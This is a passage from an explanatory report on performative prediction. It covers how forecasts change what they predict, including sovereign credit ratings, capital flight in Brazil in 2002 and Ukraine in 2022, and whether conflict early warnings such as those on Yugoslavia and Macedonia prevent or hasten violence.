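- A model is performatively optimal if its expected error, on the data that its own use produces, is at least as low as every other model's error on the data that *that* model's use would produce.

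One of their examples, about a biased coin, can be recast with countries to show the difference. Half the countries are fragile and half are solid. The model has one parameter, θ, and forecasts a default risk of 50% + θ for fragile countries and 50% − θ for solid ones. Lenders react by leaving the fragile countries and favouring the solid ones, so the true risks are 60% + 0.3θ and 40% − 0.3θ. The solid countries mirror the fragile ones, so the table shows only the fragile ones.

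| Model | Forecast for fragile countries | True risk after reactions | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before lenders reacted | 60% | 63% | 0.234 |
| Performatively stable | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.230 |
| Performatively optimal | 75% | 67.5% | 0.225 |

Retraining the model repeatedly leads to the stable model. The first model forecasts that 60% of fragile countries will default, but 63% do. Engineers retrain it to forecast 63%, which raises the true risk to 63.9%. After a few more rounds, the forecast and the true risk both reach 64.3%.

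Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining will converge like this under a condition on three quantities. The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can move for each unit of change in the parameters, measured by the "earth mover's distance", the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The strong convexity of the error, γ, describes how sharply the error rises as a model moves away from the best one. The smoothness, β, limits how quickly the slope of the error can change when the data or the parameters change. If ε is less than γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to that model by at most εβ/γ.

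Retraining moves the model towards the best fit, while the readers' reaction moves the best fit itself. The process settles if the first effect is stronger. For a single probability under squared error, β and γ are equal, so the response function's slope must stay between −1 and 1. The helpful neighbours example meets this condition with a slope of −0.5, and the remaining distance halved each time, as the theorem requires. The run on a state does not meet it, because its slope reaches about 1.25, and neither does the threshold example, where the slope is infinite.

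Perdomo and colleagues give counterexamples showing that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the three properties is missing. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a stability result that requires no condition on the distribution map. It applies to any learning algorithm whose average error, over time, becomes no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. Where no single forecast is stable, as in the threshold country, such an algorithm can only settle on a mixture of forecasts.

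For forecasts of instability, the most doubtful assumption in the original theory is that the distribution map has no memory. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that, under this assumption, the environment always reacts to a model as if it were the first one anyone had used. Lenders who lost money after ignoring the last warning will probably react differently to the next one, and a government that survived a run may have built up reserves. Other researchers have extended the theory to environments with memory, but a ministry would still have to find out how earlier forecasts affect its own readers' reactions.

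### Learning and steering

The optimal model in the table overstates the risk for fragile countries, forecasting 75% when the true risk is 67.5%. It still has a lower expected error than the stable model, whose forecasts match the true risks. The overstated forecast leads lenders to move from fragile countries to solid ones. This pushes the risks further from 50%, which makes outcomes easier to predict.

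Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split any such improvement into two parts. Learning means fitting the world as it is under the current model. Steering means moving the world to a state where errors are smaller. Suppose the stable model is in use and engineers consider replacing it with the optimal one. On the existing data the replacement looks like a mistake, because it would raise the expected Brier score from 0.230 to 0.241. Once lenders have reacted to it, the score falls to 0.225. The model learned nothing and in fact fits the old data worse. Steering accounts for the whole gain, and the price is that about three more of every 100 fragile countries default. (Three fewer of every 100 solid countries do, which is little comfort to the fragile ones.)

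Ordinary retraining would never find this model. Engineers can check whether a model is stable by collecting data while it is in use and retraining. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that to check whether it is optimal, engineers would have to know how every other possible model would perform on the data that model would produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because the data it produces never contradict it, even when a model with a smaller error exists. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several other procedures, including prediction markets, also end at or near fixed points.

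Stable and optimal models are close together when reactions are weak. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L measures how strongly the error depends on the data. If nobody acts on a model, ε = 0 and the two coincide. Steering becomes worthwhile as readers trust the model more and respond to it more strongly.

### Calibrated but uninformative

Retraining can fail when readers' reactions are strong or sudden. Perdomo proved in 2025 that a forecaster can still reach calibration efficiently for any response function, provided outcomes stay within a bounded range. The forecaster does not need to know how readers will react, and the response function does not need to be continuous.

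The algorithm he uses as an illustration works through cases in sequence. Before each forecast, it weights its past errors, giving the most weight to cases with similar facts and similar forecasts. It then searches for a number at which the weighted errors cancel out, moving up if its forecasts for such countries have been too low and down if they have been too high. After many cases, the finished forecaster handles each new country by picking one of its past rules at random. This random choice lets it cope with thresholds, as the mixture of 49% and 50% does. The calibration error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many. A bank with a million borrowers can gather that many easily, but a ministry that watches for coups would need a very long time.

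Perdomo also showed that calibrated forecasts can be of very little use. Suppose each country's true risk is always one percentage point higher than the published forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point lower if it is above 50%. A forecaster who chooses at random between 50% and slightly above 50% is calibrated by any test too coarse to distinguish the two. About half the countries break down, but the forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes. Their expected Brier score is 0.25, the same as for forecasting 50% for every country.

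A forecast of 0% would have lowered the true risk to 1%, and a forecast of 100% would have raised it to 99%. Either would have had an expected score of 0.01, so the calibrated forecaster has almost the worst error available. Perdomo concludes that a good predictor must also steer the outcome. For forecasts of civil war, that advice is dangerous unless someone first decides which outcome to steer toward, because squared error scores near-certain peace and near-certain war equally well. He mentions that engineers can choose an error measure that rewards the outcome people want. They would then be openly building a policy goal into the model.

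### Changing the world and learning from it

These results mostly concern forecasters who see the whole population that reacts to their forecasts. A ministry usually tries out a warning system in a few countries before extending it. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *Performative Learning Theory*. They derived upper limits on how much worse a model could perform on the wider population than on its training data, when people in either the training sample or that population may react to its forecasts.

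The limits grow with the share of people in the sample who react, so a forecaster faces a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. In the worst case, the forecasts come true in the sample but turn out wrong in the population. This could happen to a ministry that tested its warnings in countries with nervous lenders, where they seemed to come true, and then extended them to countries with helpful neighbours.

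Rodemann and colleagues illustrated the trade-off with German employment records. When a model predicts that people are likely to stay unemployed, job centres may offer them training, which helps some of them find work. In a sample of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 3% (1,816) had changed in at least one recorded respect after 14 days. With 95% confidence, the error of a model retrained on the changed data would be at most 0.30 units higher on the whole population than on those data. That margin is wide, since always forecasting 50% gives an error of 0.69 on the same scale. Of the 0.30, 0.01 came from the limited size of the sample and 0.29 from the 3% who had changed.

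This was a demonstration of the formula, and the real error could be far smaller than the limit. In a second exercise, they simulated job centres that gave training to between 1% and 50% of the unemployed, and they assumed the training always worked. The more people the centres helped, the less reliable the guarantee became. The researchers advise continuing to use the original model, trained before anyone reacted, for forecasts about new people, and using the later data to estimate how strongly people respond.

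A ministry that followed this advice would keep separate records of how well its forecasts matched events and how much they changed them. The first record can't replace the second. Suppose the ministry publishes a 90% risk of default for each of ten governments that follow the run formula, and nine of them default. Its forecasts were perfectly calibrated. If it had published 10% for each and only one had defaulted, its forecasts would have been just as well calibrated, with eight fewer defaults.

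## Do forecasts of political risk drive capital out of a country?

Warnings about a country's politics or debts lead investors to move some money out, and they make borrowing more expensive. The evidence that they cause governments to default is much weaker. Economists have learned most about these effects from credit ratings, which forecast whether a borrower will pay, because rating agencies announce every change on a known date. Evidence on warnings about elections and wars comes mostly from single cases.

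### How lenders bring about the default they fear

A lender who expects trouble can refuse to renew a loan or charge more for it. Suppose lenders want to earn 4% a year on average and expect to lose half of what a government owes them if it defaults. If they think the risk of default is 5%, they need to charge about 6.7%. If a forecast raises their estimate to 20%, they need to charge about 15.6%. A government that owes 60% of GDP and has to renew all of it within a year would then pay an extra 5.3% of GDP in interest. Few governments could raise that much in new taxes, so default becomes more likely even if the forecast was wrong.

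The same forecast does far less damage to a government with long-term debt, because the higher rate applies only to the bonds it has to replace. If it replaces a sixth of its bonds each year, the extra cost in the first year is about 0.9% of GDP. El-Shagi and von Schweinitz (2016), in *The joint dynamics of sovereign ratings and government bond yields*, point out that interest rates must therefore stay high for a long time to do serious harm, unless the debt is very short-term. Usually only countries with low ratings have such short-term debt.

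Lenders also watch each other. Martínez and Santiso's *Financial Markets and Politics* (2003) quotes Mohamed El-Erian, who managed the world's largest emerging-market bond fund at the investment firm PIMCO, on how his firm dealt with political "noise". The firm asked whether the noise could hurt the country's ability or willingness to pay, and then how other investors would react. An investor who thinks a warning is nonsense may still sell if he expects others to believe it. Such reactions can give the response function several fixed points, as in the run on a state.

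Lenders and forecasters follow the same news, though, so selling after a downgrade may not be a result of it.

### Brazil, 2002

In March 2002 bankers were optimistic about Brazil. After a meeting of the Inter-American Development Bank there, Merrill Lynch reported that a candidate from the governing coalition would probably win October's presidential election. Then polls showed strong support for Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of the left-wing Workers' Party, who had previously talked about restructuring the country's debt. Investors were already nervous because Argentina had defaulted a few months earlier.

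Between May 1 and May 9, ABN Amro, Goldman Sachs, Santander and Deutsche Bank all stopped recommending that clients hold more Brazilian debt than usual. Lula said that "adventurers" had written such assessments, according to MercoPress' *Brazil* (2002). A newspaper quoted President Fernando Henrique Cardoso as saying that banks must learn to respect democracy. Brazilian officials publicly objected to Santander's downgrade. The bank nearly fired its 12 government-debt analysts, but instead told them to stop sharing their recommendations with the press.

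On June 6 Goldman Sachs introduced the "Lulameter", which used the exchange rate to estimate the probability currency traders gave to a Lula victory. According to Andrade and Kohlscheen (2010), *Pessimistic Foreign Investors and Turmoil in Emerging Markets*, Goldman concluded that traders were too optimistic about how the currency would fare if he won, and it advised clients to protect themselves. Clients would do that by selling the Brazilian real, which would itself weaken the currency.

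A dollar cost 2.30 reais at the start of the year and more than 3.50 by July. The spread on Brazil's bonds, the extra interest they paid over US government bonds, passed 20 percentage points. In July, $1.1 billion left through one type of account held by non-residents, twice as much as in June. From mid-May to early October, foreigners made 29.9% of sales on the Brazilian stock exchange but only 24.8% of purchases. A dollar invested in Brazilian shares on January 1 was worth 38 cents by the end of September.

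The selling made the government's debts harder to pay. About half of its domestic debt had interest rates that moved with the market, and another 30% was linked to the dollar. A rise in the dollar from 2.30 to 3.50 reais would add about 16% to the domestic debt through the dollar-linked part alone. The government had arranged for little debt to fall due around the election, but investors refused to buy bonds that would mature under the next president. It had to sell bonds that matured before the end of 2002 instead, so large repayments fell due in the months it had tried to keep clear. These changes are the clearest sign in the Brazilian case that lenders' fears were creating some of the risk they were worried about.

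In early August Barclays Capital estimated a 45% chance that Brazil would restructure its domestic debt within three to six months, and a 35% chance that it would default on private foreign debt. These estimates were plausible, because J.P. Morgan had found 11 other countries whose spreads had passed 20 points, and six of them had defaulted or exchanged their bonds under distress.

On August 7 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) agreed to lend Brazil $30 billion, and all the main candidates promised to honour the agreement. The relief lasted only a few days, and in late September Goldman Sachs and Merrill Lynch advised clients to hold less Brazilian debt than usual. Spreads began to fall in mid-October, before Lula won the second round on October 27. He chose an economic team that investors trusted and kept the previous government's main economic policies, and Brazil did not default.

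The banks' warnings were probably not the main cause of the panic, because investors could read the polls themselves. Martínez and Santiso compared Lula's poll numbers with Brazil's spread relative to other emerging markets. The correlation was 0.98 from January to May 2002, but it had also been 0.92 during the 1994 campaign, eight years before the Lulameter existed. After May 2002, the spread kept rising while Lula's support slipped. Martínez and Santiso attribute this to the rise of a second left-wing candidate and to the growing debt burden.

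There is better evidence that foreign investors overreacted. Brazil's central bank regularly asked banks and other firms to forecast the exchange rate. Andrade and Kohlscheen examined the forecasts of 103 of these firms, 43 of them foreign-owned. From August 2002 to February 2003, the foreign-owned firms expected the real to be about 5% weaker at the end of 2004 than the Brazilian-owned firms did, and their forecasts were less accurate. Goldman Sachs was even more pessimistic, predicting in October 2002 that a dollar would cost 4.40 reais a year later. The average forecast was 3.66 among foreign-owned firms and 3.51 among Brazilian-owned ones.

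Share prices also fell more in periods when foreigners sold more, and the same amount of net selling was associated with a fall nearly five times as large in 2002 as in 2003–2004. Andrade and Kohlscheen accept that bad news could have caused both the selling and the falls, but they think the survey makes it more likely that foreign pessimism deepened the crisis.

Pressure from investors may have changed what Lula did, so the banks were not necessarily wrong about him. He promised to honour the IMF agreement at a time when refusing could have sunk the currency. About 80% of the loan was to be paid out after the new president took office, which gave the winner a strong reason to keep to the IMF's budget targets. Goldman wrote in September that whoever won would have to appoint a strong economic team, and Lula later appointed one.

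But Lula had started to court business before the worst of the selling. MercoPress reported on May 6 that he had started wearing Armani suits and dining with business leaders. He had already lost three presidential elections, which was reason enough to move towards the centre. Pressure from the markets probably left him with fewer options, but nobody can observe what he would have done without it. If it did influence him, the warnings helped cause the fall in the currency that they predicted, but also helped prevent the default.

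### Ukraine, January and February 2022

By late January 2022 Russia had about 130,000 troops near Ukraine's borders, and the United States was warning that an invasion might be imminent. On January 28 President Volodymyr Zelensky told foreign journalists that this talk was causing panic and hurting the economy. He said 12.5 billion hryvnia (about $446 million) had left the country as a result, according to *Zelensky calls on other countries, media to not cause fear* (Kossov, 2022).

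The day after the hryvnia closed at its lowest level against the dollar in seven years, Zelensky asked, "This is panic — how much does it cost for our state?" (The Moscow Times, *Ukraine Leader Urges West Not to Stir 'Panic' Over Russia Tensions*, 2022). The United States, Britain and Australia had also ordered their diplomats' families to leave Ukraine. Investors could infer from such an order what these governments expected, even without a published forecast.

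Zelensky's figure fits the bond data. The Polish research institute OSW reports in *Risks to the Ukrainian economy caused by Russian pressure* (2022) that foreigners' holdings of hryvnia bonds fell from $3.3 billion to $2.85 billion in January. In mid-January the central bank sold nearly $1.5 billion to support the currency. The market then calmed, and the bank rebuilt its reserves by almost $600 million in the first half of February.

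The best evidence that the warnings themselves mattered comes from Monday, February 14. According to reports over the weekend, war was very likely within days. The central bank had to spend $377 million in the first hour after the market opened, and the hryvnia then stabilised. But Russia began naval exercises the same day that closed off much of the Black Sea and the Sea of Azov, so even this episode does not isolate the effect of the warnings. The central bank's largest sales also came around the time that hackers attacked Ukrainian government websites in mid-January.

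The Ukrainian government estimated that reports of a possible invasion were costing the country $2–3 billion a month. OSW judged this estimate several times too high. The fear of war also led other governments to promise financial support. By late February the United States had promised $1 billion in loan guarantees and the European Union €1.2 billion in aid, and France, Canada and Germany had made further offers. These promises were worth several times what foreigners had withdrawn from the bond market.

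Russia invaded on February 24, so the investors who had sold were right. The warnings had a financial cost, but there is little reason to think that the sales made the attack more likely, because the decision to invade was Vladimir Putin's. In Brazil, by contrast, lenders could bring about the default they feared by refusing to lend.

Defenders of the warnings argue that this cost was justified. Publishing Russia's plans could deter an attack by removing surprise, and it gave allies time to agree on sanctions and send weapons. The warnings did not deter Russia, though public warnings might still prevent other wars, and they can help countries prepare even when deterrence fails. Zelensky himself wanted more action before an attack, and at the same press conference he asked why other countries were considering sanctions only "after the fact".

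### Does money leave because of a downgrade?

Agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's rate governments on a scale from AAA, the safest, down to default, in steps called notches. Gande and Parsley (2010), in *Sovereign Credit Ratings, Transparency and International Portfolio Flows*, matched rating changes to the monthly holdings of hundreds of share funds in 85 countries from 1996 to 2002. In the month of a one-notch downgrade, the funds withdrew an average of $89.3 million, or 5.5% of what they had invested in the country. Upgrades had no detectable effect. Ferreira and Gama (2007) found that when one country lost a notch, share returns in other countries, measured relative to the United States, fell by about half a percentage point over two days, while upgrades made no significant difference.

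The effect also depended on corruption. In less corrupt countries, a one-notch downgrade led to no significant outflow. Gande and Parsley argue that this is because investors in these countries have better information of their own, so a downgrade surprises them less. This suggests that a rating matters most where investors have little other information.

Monthly data cannot show whether the money left before or after the downgrade. *Do Credit Rating Agencies Add to the Dynamics of Emerging Market Crises?* (Kräussl, 2003) uses daily data on 302 announcements about 28 emerging markets from 1997 to 2000. It combines exchange rates, short-term interest rates and share prices into an index of market pressure, which rises when a country is in trouble.

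| Announcement | Change in pressure over the ten days before | On the day and the day after | Over the next ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downgrade | +2.4% | +3.1% | +4.4% |
| Warning of a possible downgrade | +3.3% | +4.4% | +5.1% |
| Upgrade | −1.0% (not significant) | −1.2% | −1.3% (not significant) |

Pressure was already rising before downgrades, so the rating agencies were partly following the market. El-Shagi and von Schweinitz found a similar pattern over longer periods. In their data, government borrowing costs tended to peak around the time of a downgrade and then fall. If downgrades usually started crises, costs would more often rise afterwards.

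Kräussl's other results are mixed. When an agency first put a country on watch for a downgrade or an upgrade, markets reacted strongly to that notice, and the rating change itself had no significant effect. Changes that came without such notice moved the index by nearly 10% in total. But for 181 of the 302 announcements, Kräussl found a news story that could explain the agency's decision, and the effect was weaker for the rest. In a separate regression, the average rating action moved the index by 1.1%, less than the 1.8% that the index moved on an ordinary day. Kräussl concludes that agencies have a substantial influence on lending to emerging markets, which is a stronger claim than this regression supports.

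### Firms caught by their government's rating

The most convincing evidence that ratings cause harm comes from a rule of thumb called the sovereign ceiling. Agencies rarely give a firm a higher rating than its government. If a government's rating falls from A to A−, the rating of a firm at A will usually fall too, even if its business is as sound as before. A firm rated BBB is still below the ceiling and can keep its rating.

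In *The Real Effects of Credit Ratings*, Almeida, Cunha and colleagues (2017) compared 73 firms rated at or above their government with firms rated below it, matched on country, year, size, debt, government ownership and several other traits. In the year of a government downgrade, the 73 firms cut their investment from 26.6% of their capital to 17.7%, a fall of 8.9 percentage points. The matched firms cut theirs by 2.6 points. Interest rates on bonds also rose more for the 73 firms than for the matched firms.

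This comparison largely avoids the problem of shared news. Both groups faced the same national economy, and the firms at the ceiling had better credit quality, so a recession should not have hurt them more. The most likely reason for the difference is that their ratings fell. A lower rating can shut a firm out of some investors' portfolios, trigger higher interest payments written into its loans, and force banks to hold more capital against its debts. Almeida and colleagues found larger effects where a downgrade mattered more for bank capital rules, but they treat this result with caution because they had only 73 firms.

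The study measures only the extra harm to firms at the ceiling. If a downgrade frightened investors away from every firm in the country equally, the comparison would not detect that effect. The study also does not directly test whether the government became more likely to default.

Kladakis and Skouralis (2025), in *Sovereign credit rating downgrades and Growth-at-Risk*, studied 33 countries from 1990 to 2023. After accounting for current growth, credit, house prices and stock-market volatility, they found that average growth over the year after a downgrade was 1.11 percentage points lower than otherwise expected. The effect on the worst outcomes was larger, with the growth rate that a country would fall below only one time in twenty dropping by 2.95 points. Upgrades raised that rate by only 0.45 points, and this result was inconsistent.

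These estimates could still reflect bad news that the rating agencies knew about but the model did not include. To address this, Kladakis and Skouralis counted how often large banks' annual reports mentioned sovereign credit ratings, and used the count to predict rating changes. Later growth cannot have affected reports that banks had already published. But banks probably write more about ratings when they are worried about a country's economy, so the method may not remove the effect of the omitted news.

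A comparison over time gives better support for a causal effect. After the 2008 financial crisis, many governments adopted rules to reduce investors' reliance on ratings. The loss of growth in the worst outcomes was 5.0 points before these rules and 2.0 points after them. If downgrades merely reflected bad news, rules about ratings should not have changed the loss that followed. However, much else also changed after 2008. The results are less clear for poorer countries, which supplied only about a sixth of the data. The effect was small and not statistically significant when these countries were analysed separately, but large when they were analysed together with rich countries.

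### Does a downgrade start a slide into default?

Politicians often blame rating agencies for a vicious circle, in which a downgrade raises interest rates and the higher rates lead to another downgrade. El-Shagi and von Schweinitz tested this with data on 46 countries since 1980. They estimated two curves, one for the interest rate that each rating tends to produce and one for the rating that each interest rate tends to produce. If the circle existed, the curves would cross a second time at low ratings and high interest rates. This second crossing would be like the fixed point at 90% in the run on a state.

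They found only one crossing, at high ratings and low interest rates, and 98% of their simulations had no bad equilibrium. Even a country rated B, already deep in speculative territory, had only a 2% chance of going on to default after simulated downgrades in two consecutive months. They could not rule out a temporary slide into default for countries that already had the worst ratings.

Downgrades at the bottom of the scale were still expensive. A fall from B+ to B− raised interest rates for more than six years, by about three percentage points at the peak. A fall from B− to CCC raised them for more than a decade, by more than 12 points at the peak. A government with mostly short-term debt could struggle to survive an increase that large.

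These results are strong evidence against the idea that a downgrade alone can ruin a sound government, but they are less reassuring about fragile governments. Nearly 60% of the ratings in the data were high-grade, so the model is based on few countries near default. It also predicts a median of more than eighty years for a country to return from default to the good equilibrium.

After agencies downgraded Greece in June 2010, its interest rates stayed close to the predictions of El-Shagi and von Schweinitz's model until about the end of the year, then departed from them. They infer that the downgrades did not cause the later collapse and that worsening economic conditions probably did. But the model includes only ratings and interest rates, so it cannot distinguish worsening conditions from a panic that started some other way, such as a run by lenders who were watching each other rather than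 the agencies.

### From credit ratings to forecasts of coups and war

None of these studies measures how much money leaves a country when someone forecasts a coup. The findings on ratings are a rough guide at best, and some of the differences between ratings and coup forecasts make the forecasts less influential.

Many funds are allowed to hold only bonds that an agency rates as investment grade (BBB− or higher), so a downgrade below that level can force them to sell even if they disagree with it. No comparable rule requires a bank to sell when VIEWS raises its estimate for a country. The harm that Almeida and colleagues identified depends largely on such rules and on the sovereign ceiling, so conflict forecasts should not cause most of it. That would change if lenders or insurers wrote a forecaster's probabilities into their contracts.

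A coup also depends less directly on investors than a default does, because capital flight has to cause hardship and officers then have to decide to act. Suppose a forecast of a coup frightens lenders enough to raise the risk of default by 10 percentage points, and a default would raise the risk of a coup by 20 points. The forecast then adds only two points to the risk of a coup through this channel. For an invasion, the effect may be close to zero.

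On the other hand, forecasts of political events may surprise investors more than ratings do. In El-Shagi and von Schweinitz's data, a country's ratings changed in only 3.5% of months, often after investors had reacted to the trouble. An AI system can update its forecasts every day, including for countries that few analysts follow. Kräussl's results suggest that markets react most to unexpected announcements, and Gande and Parsley's suggest that markets react most where reliable information is scarce. A sudden warning from a trusted forecaster about a little-known country would meet both conditions, so it could move more money than a typical downgrade, even though no rule forces anyone to act on it.

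How much harm such a warning can do depends heavily on the country's finances. Brazil was vulnerable in 2002 because much of its debt was tied to the dollar and to interest rates, and it had to keep selling short-term bonds. Before a ministry publishes a high estimate of political risk, it can check how much of the country's debt falls due within a year, how much is tied to the dollar, and whether the central bank has enough reserves to get through a few weeks of panic.

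## Do warnings of conflict prevent it or hasten it?

Most warnings of conflict probably neither prevent it nor hasten it, because the governments that receive them do little in response. Good evidence shows that peacekeepers make renewed war less likely, but it is much harder to show that a forecast has ever prevented a war or brought down a state.

### From forecast to effect

A warning can prevent a war only if forecasters issue it, officials believe it and act on it, and the action works. The share of wars that warnings prevent is the product of the success rates at each step. *Practices, Principles and Promises of Conflict Early Warning Systems* (Sweijs and Teer, 2022) uses similar steps in a review of eleven such systems.

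Suppose forecasters warn of 90% of the wars that would otherwise break out, officials believe 40% of the warnings and act on half of those, and a quarter of their actions prevent the war. Warnings then prevent 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 4.5% of wars. Warning of every war would raise this to only 5%, while doubling any of the other three rates would raise it to 9%. In practice the rates affect each other, since officials would probably believe a more accurate forecaster more often.

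With rates this low, forecasts hardly change what they predict on average. If a country's risk of war is 60%, a warning lowers it to an average of 57%, and the ordinary Brier score works almost as well as it does for weather forecasts. But this average combines many countries where officials did not act with a few where they did and the risk fell to 45%.

### Why officials do so little

Researchers call the failure to act on warnings the "warning-response gap". *The Effects of Cognitive Biases on Early Warning* (Woocher, 2008) uses psychological research to explain it. Analysts tend to overestimate risks, partly because they remember coups that happened better than coups that could have happened but didn't. Describing a scenario in detail also makes it seem more likely. Policymakers tend to prefer the risk of a large loss later to a certain, smaller loss now. Woocher's evidence comes mainly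 from general studies of judgement, not from records of how officials handled warnings, so it can't show how much of the gap these biases explain.

Officials may also have good reasons to hesitate. Mueller and Rauh (2016), in *Why we fail to prevent civil wars*, found that catching almost 90% of civil wars a year ahead would require about 12 warnings for each war. The need is obvious once fighting starts, but by their rough calculation, waiting until then only reduces the number of interventions per success from five to three, and prevention becomes much harder once a war has begun.

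### Yugoslavia, 1990

In *Yugoslavia Transformed*, a joint estimate issued on October 18, 1990, the US intelligence agencies predicted that Yugoslavia's federal system would be gone within a year and that the state would probably dissolve within two. Slovenia and Croatia declared independence in June 1991, and war followed.

The agencies got some details wrong. They thought a full-scale war between the republics was unlikely, according to the US State Department's *The Breakup of Yugoslavia, 1990–1992*. They also expected early fighting in Kosovo, which did not happen, and civil war came faster than they had predicted. Still, no agency dissented from the forecast, and few political forecasts have been so clear and so nearly right.

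*Unheeded Warning of War* (Treverton and Miles, 2015), a study for the CIA, found that the 1990 US intelligence estimate on Yugoslavia had "no apparent impact on policy". Senior officials were preparing for war with Iraq and worrying about the Soviet Union. James Dobbins, then acting head of the State Department's European bureau, recalled that a crisis still a year away was something to deal with later. European governments had dismissed American warnings earlier in 1990 and asked Washington to wait until after Serbia's elections in December.

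Knowledge of Yugoslavia did not lead officials to act on the warning either. National Security Advisor Brent Scowcroft and Deputy Secretary of State Lawrence Eagleburger had both served in Belgrade. Treverton and Miles suggest that such officials found it hard to accept that the country was finished. Robert Gates, who worked with both men and later ran the CIA, said instead that they knew the history well enough to see almost no chance of fixing the conflict. By his account, the warning did not lead to action because officials thought nothing would work, not because they disbelieved it.

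The agencies had encouraged that view by writing that the United States could do little to keep Yugoslavia together. They offered no policy options. One official told Treverton and Miles that the estimate should have included scenarios for managing the breakup. Marten van Heuven, the intelligence officer who commissioned it, replied that the estimate was not meant to recommend policy, and that the agencies would probably not have agreed unanimously if it had included such material.

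Warren Zimmermann, the American ambassador in Belgrade, feared that the estimate would become a self-fulfilling prophecy because its claim that nothing could be done might "take the heart out of American efforts" to prevent the worst. A forecast can therefore make a war more likely by discouraging people who might have helped prevent it.

The conclusions became public after 41 days, when the *New York Times* reported that the CIA expected a breakup and probably a civil war. Treverton and Miles say someone leaked the estimate. The reporter, David Binder, denies having seen it, though officials could have described it to him. Binder (2006) says in *Estimating Yugoslavia* that the story caused a sensation in Europe but not in the United States.

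Yugoslavia would almost certainly have broken up without the estimate. Its ruling party had collapsed in January 1990, when the Slovene delegates walked out of the party congress. American policy did not shift towards accepting the breakup, and in June 1991 Secretary of State James Baker still said that the United States would not recognise Slovenia's independence.

The evidence that the estimate hardly affected American policy is fairly strong, although much of it comes from interviews more than twenty years later. There is much less evidence about how the newspaper story affected events in Yugoslavia. The story might have encouraged Slovene and Croatian leaders to think that the great powers expected their republics to leave, but neither Binder nor Treverton and Miles look into this.

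### Macedonia, 1992–1999

Two years later, a warning about another part of Yugoslavia did produce action. On November 11, 1992, President Kiro Gligorov of Macedonia asked the United Nations for observers because he feared the fighting would spread to his country. The Security Council approved a force within a month, according to the United Nations (1999). It consisted of up to 700 troops, 35 military observers and 26 police monitors, and the United States later offered about 300 more soldiers. They patrolled the borders with Albania and with what remained of Yugoslavia. This was the UN's first peacekeeping mission intended to prevent a war, and by the late 1990s it cost about $50 million a year.

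War did not spread to Macedonia while the force was there, and the UN credits the force with helping to prevent it. Stefanova, in *Preventing Violent Conflict in Europe*, argues that the timing can hardly be a coincidence, because earlier wars in the region had repeatedly drawn in Macedonia. The country also had a weak economy, hostile neighbours and severe tension between its Slav majority and Albanian minority. But Stefanova accepts that any claim of success depends on a guess about what would have happened without the force.

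The peace has other plausible explanations. Gligorov was a moderate who governed with an ethnic Albanian party, and the Yugoslav army had left Macedonia peacefully in early 1992. Macedonia was not yet a UN member and needed international recognition, which gave him another reason to want foreign troops, so his request does not prove that he thought war was likely. Even if the risk of war without the force was 30%, peace was still more likely than war.

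The mission's end is a weak test of its effect. China vetoed its renewal in February 1999, and two years later ethnic Albanian insurgents fought the Macedonian government for several months. The force might have prevented this had it stayed, but in the meantime the war in Kosovo had also sent hundreds of thousands of refugees into Macedonia and left fighters and weapons just across the border.

There is strong evidence that a warning led to the deployment, though the warning was a president's judgement and not a numerical forecast. The evidence that the deployment prevented a war is only suggestive. Formal methods for estimating what would have happened without it work best with many similar cases, and the UN has never repeated such a deployment.

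### What early action achieves

Researchers can say more about ordinary peacekeeping, because the UN has sent many missions to countries after civil wars. Page Fortna, in *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008), found that peacekeepers reduced the risk of renewed war by more than half. She took into account that they tend to go to the most difficult cases, which makes a simple comparison of countries with and without peacekeepers misleading. Håvard Hegre, Lisa Hultman and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård (2019) used simulations to estimate that the UN, with more money and stronger mandates, could have reduced major armed conflict between 2001 and 2013 by up to two thirds compared with no peacekeeping.

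These results are good evidence that action can work, but they don't show that forecasts lead to such action. Most of these missions also arrived after a war had begun.

How readily a government should respond to a warning also depends on how well its action works. Mueller and Rauh's cost model assumed that an outbreak of conflict costs $100 billion and each month of intervention $1 billion. They then used their forecasts for 2005–2020 to find the best policy under two assumptions about how often interventions succeed.

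| Assumed success rate | Intervene if next month's risk exceeds | Interventions per month | Saving over the whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.7% | About 25 | $13 trillion |
| 5% | Nearly 20% | About 10 | $1 trillion |

These thresholds are close to the risks at which an intervention would just pay for itself, which are 4% and 20%.

The estimated savings are probably much too high, because Mueller and Rauh count even a single death as an outbreak of conflict and put the cost of each outbreak at $100 billion. They also assume that the forecast itself does not change the risk, though they warn that a published forecast might.

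*The Urgency of Conflict Prevention* (Mueller, Rauh and colleagues, 2024) develops a more realistic model, in which violence makes later violence more likely. It estimates that each dollar spent on prevention saves $26 to $75 in countries without recent violence, up to $103 in high-risk countries with some recent violence, and $27 in countries already suffering heavy violence. Much of the benefit comes from avoiding repeated cycles of war. In the model, building stronger institutions at an early stage in a country with Pakistan's population costs $164 million a quarter, while responding to the worst stage of conflict costs $9.45 billion.

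These returns assume that interventions are 10% effective, meaning that in the model they shift the odds of moving towards peace or war by 10%. The researchers consider this conservative, because some of their other work suggests that interventions could reduce violence by almost half. But the model does not specify what the intervention is. The estimates show what prevention would be worth if governments could reliably achieve a 10% effect, and a finance minister would still need evidence that a particular programme achieves it.

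In the same paper, Mueller and colleagues found that the likelihood of violence fell by 1.5 to 4 percentage points after IMF lending programmes, once they adjusted for the IMF's tendency to lend to countries already at high risk. The adjustment may be incomplete, and the IMF did not make these loans because of a conflict forecast, but they are the kind of help a government might offer after a warning. Cuts in public spending raised the risk of conflict. A donor that reacts to a warning by withdrawing budget support could therefore make the predicted conflict more likely.

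### When a response backfires

Sweijs and Teer write that a warning system can do harm if hostile groups react to its findings, or if early action makes a humanitarian disaster worse. To reduce the first danger, they recommend keeping the warnings confidential.

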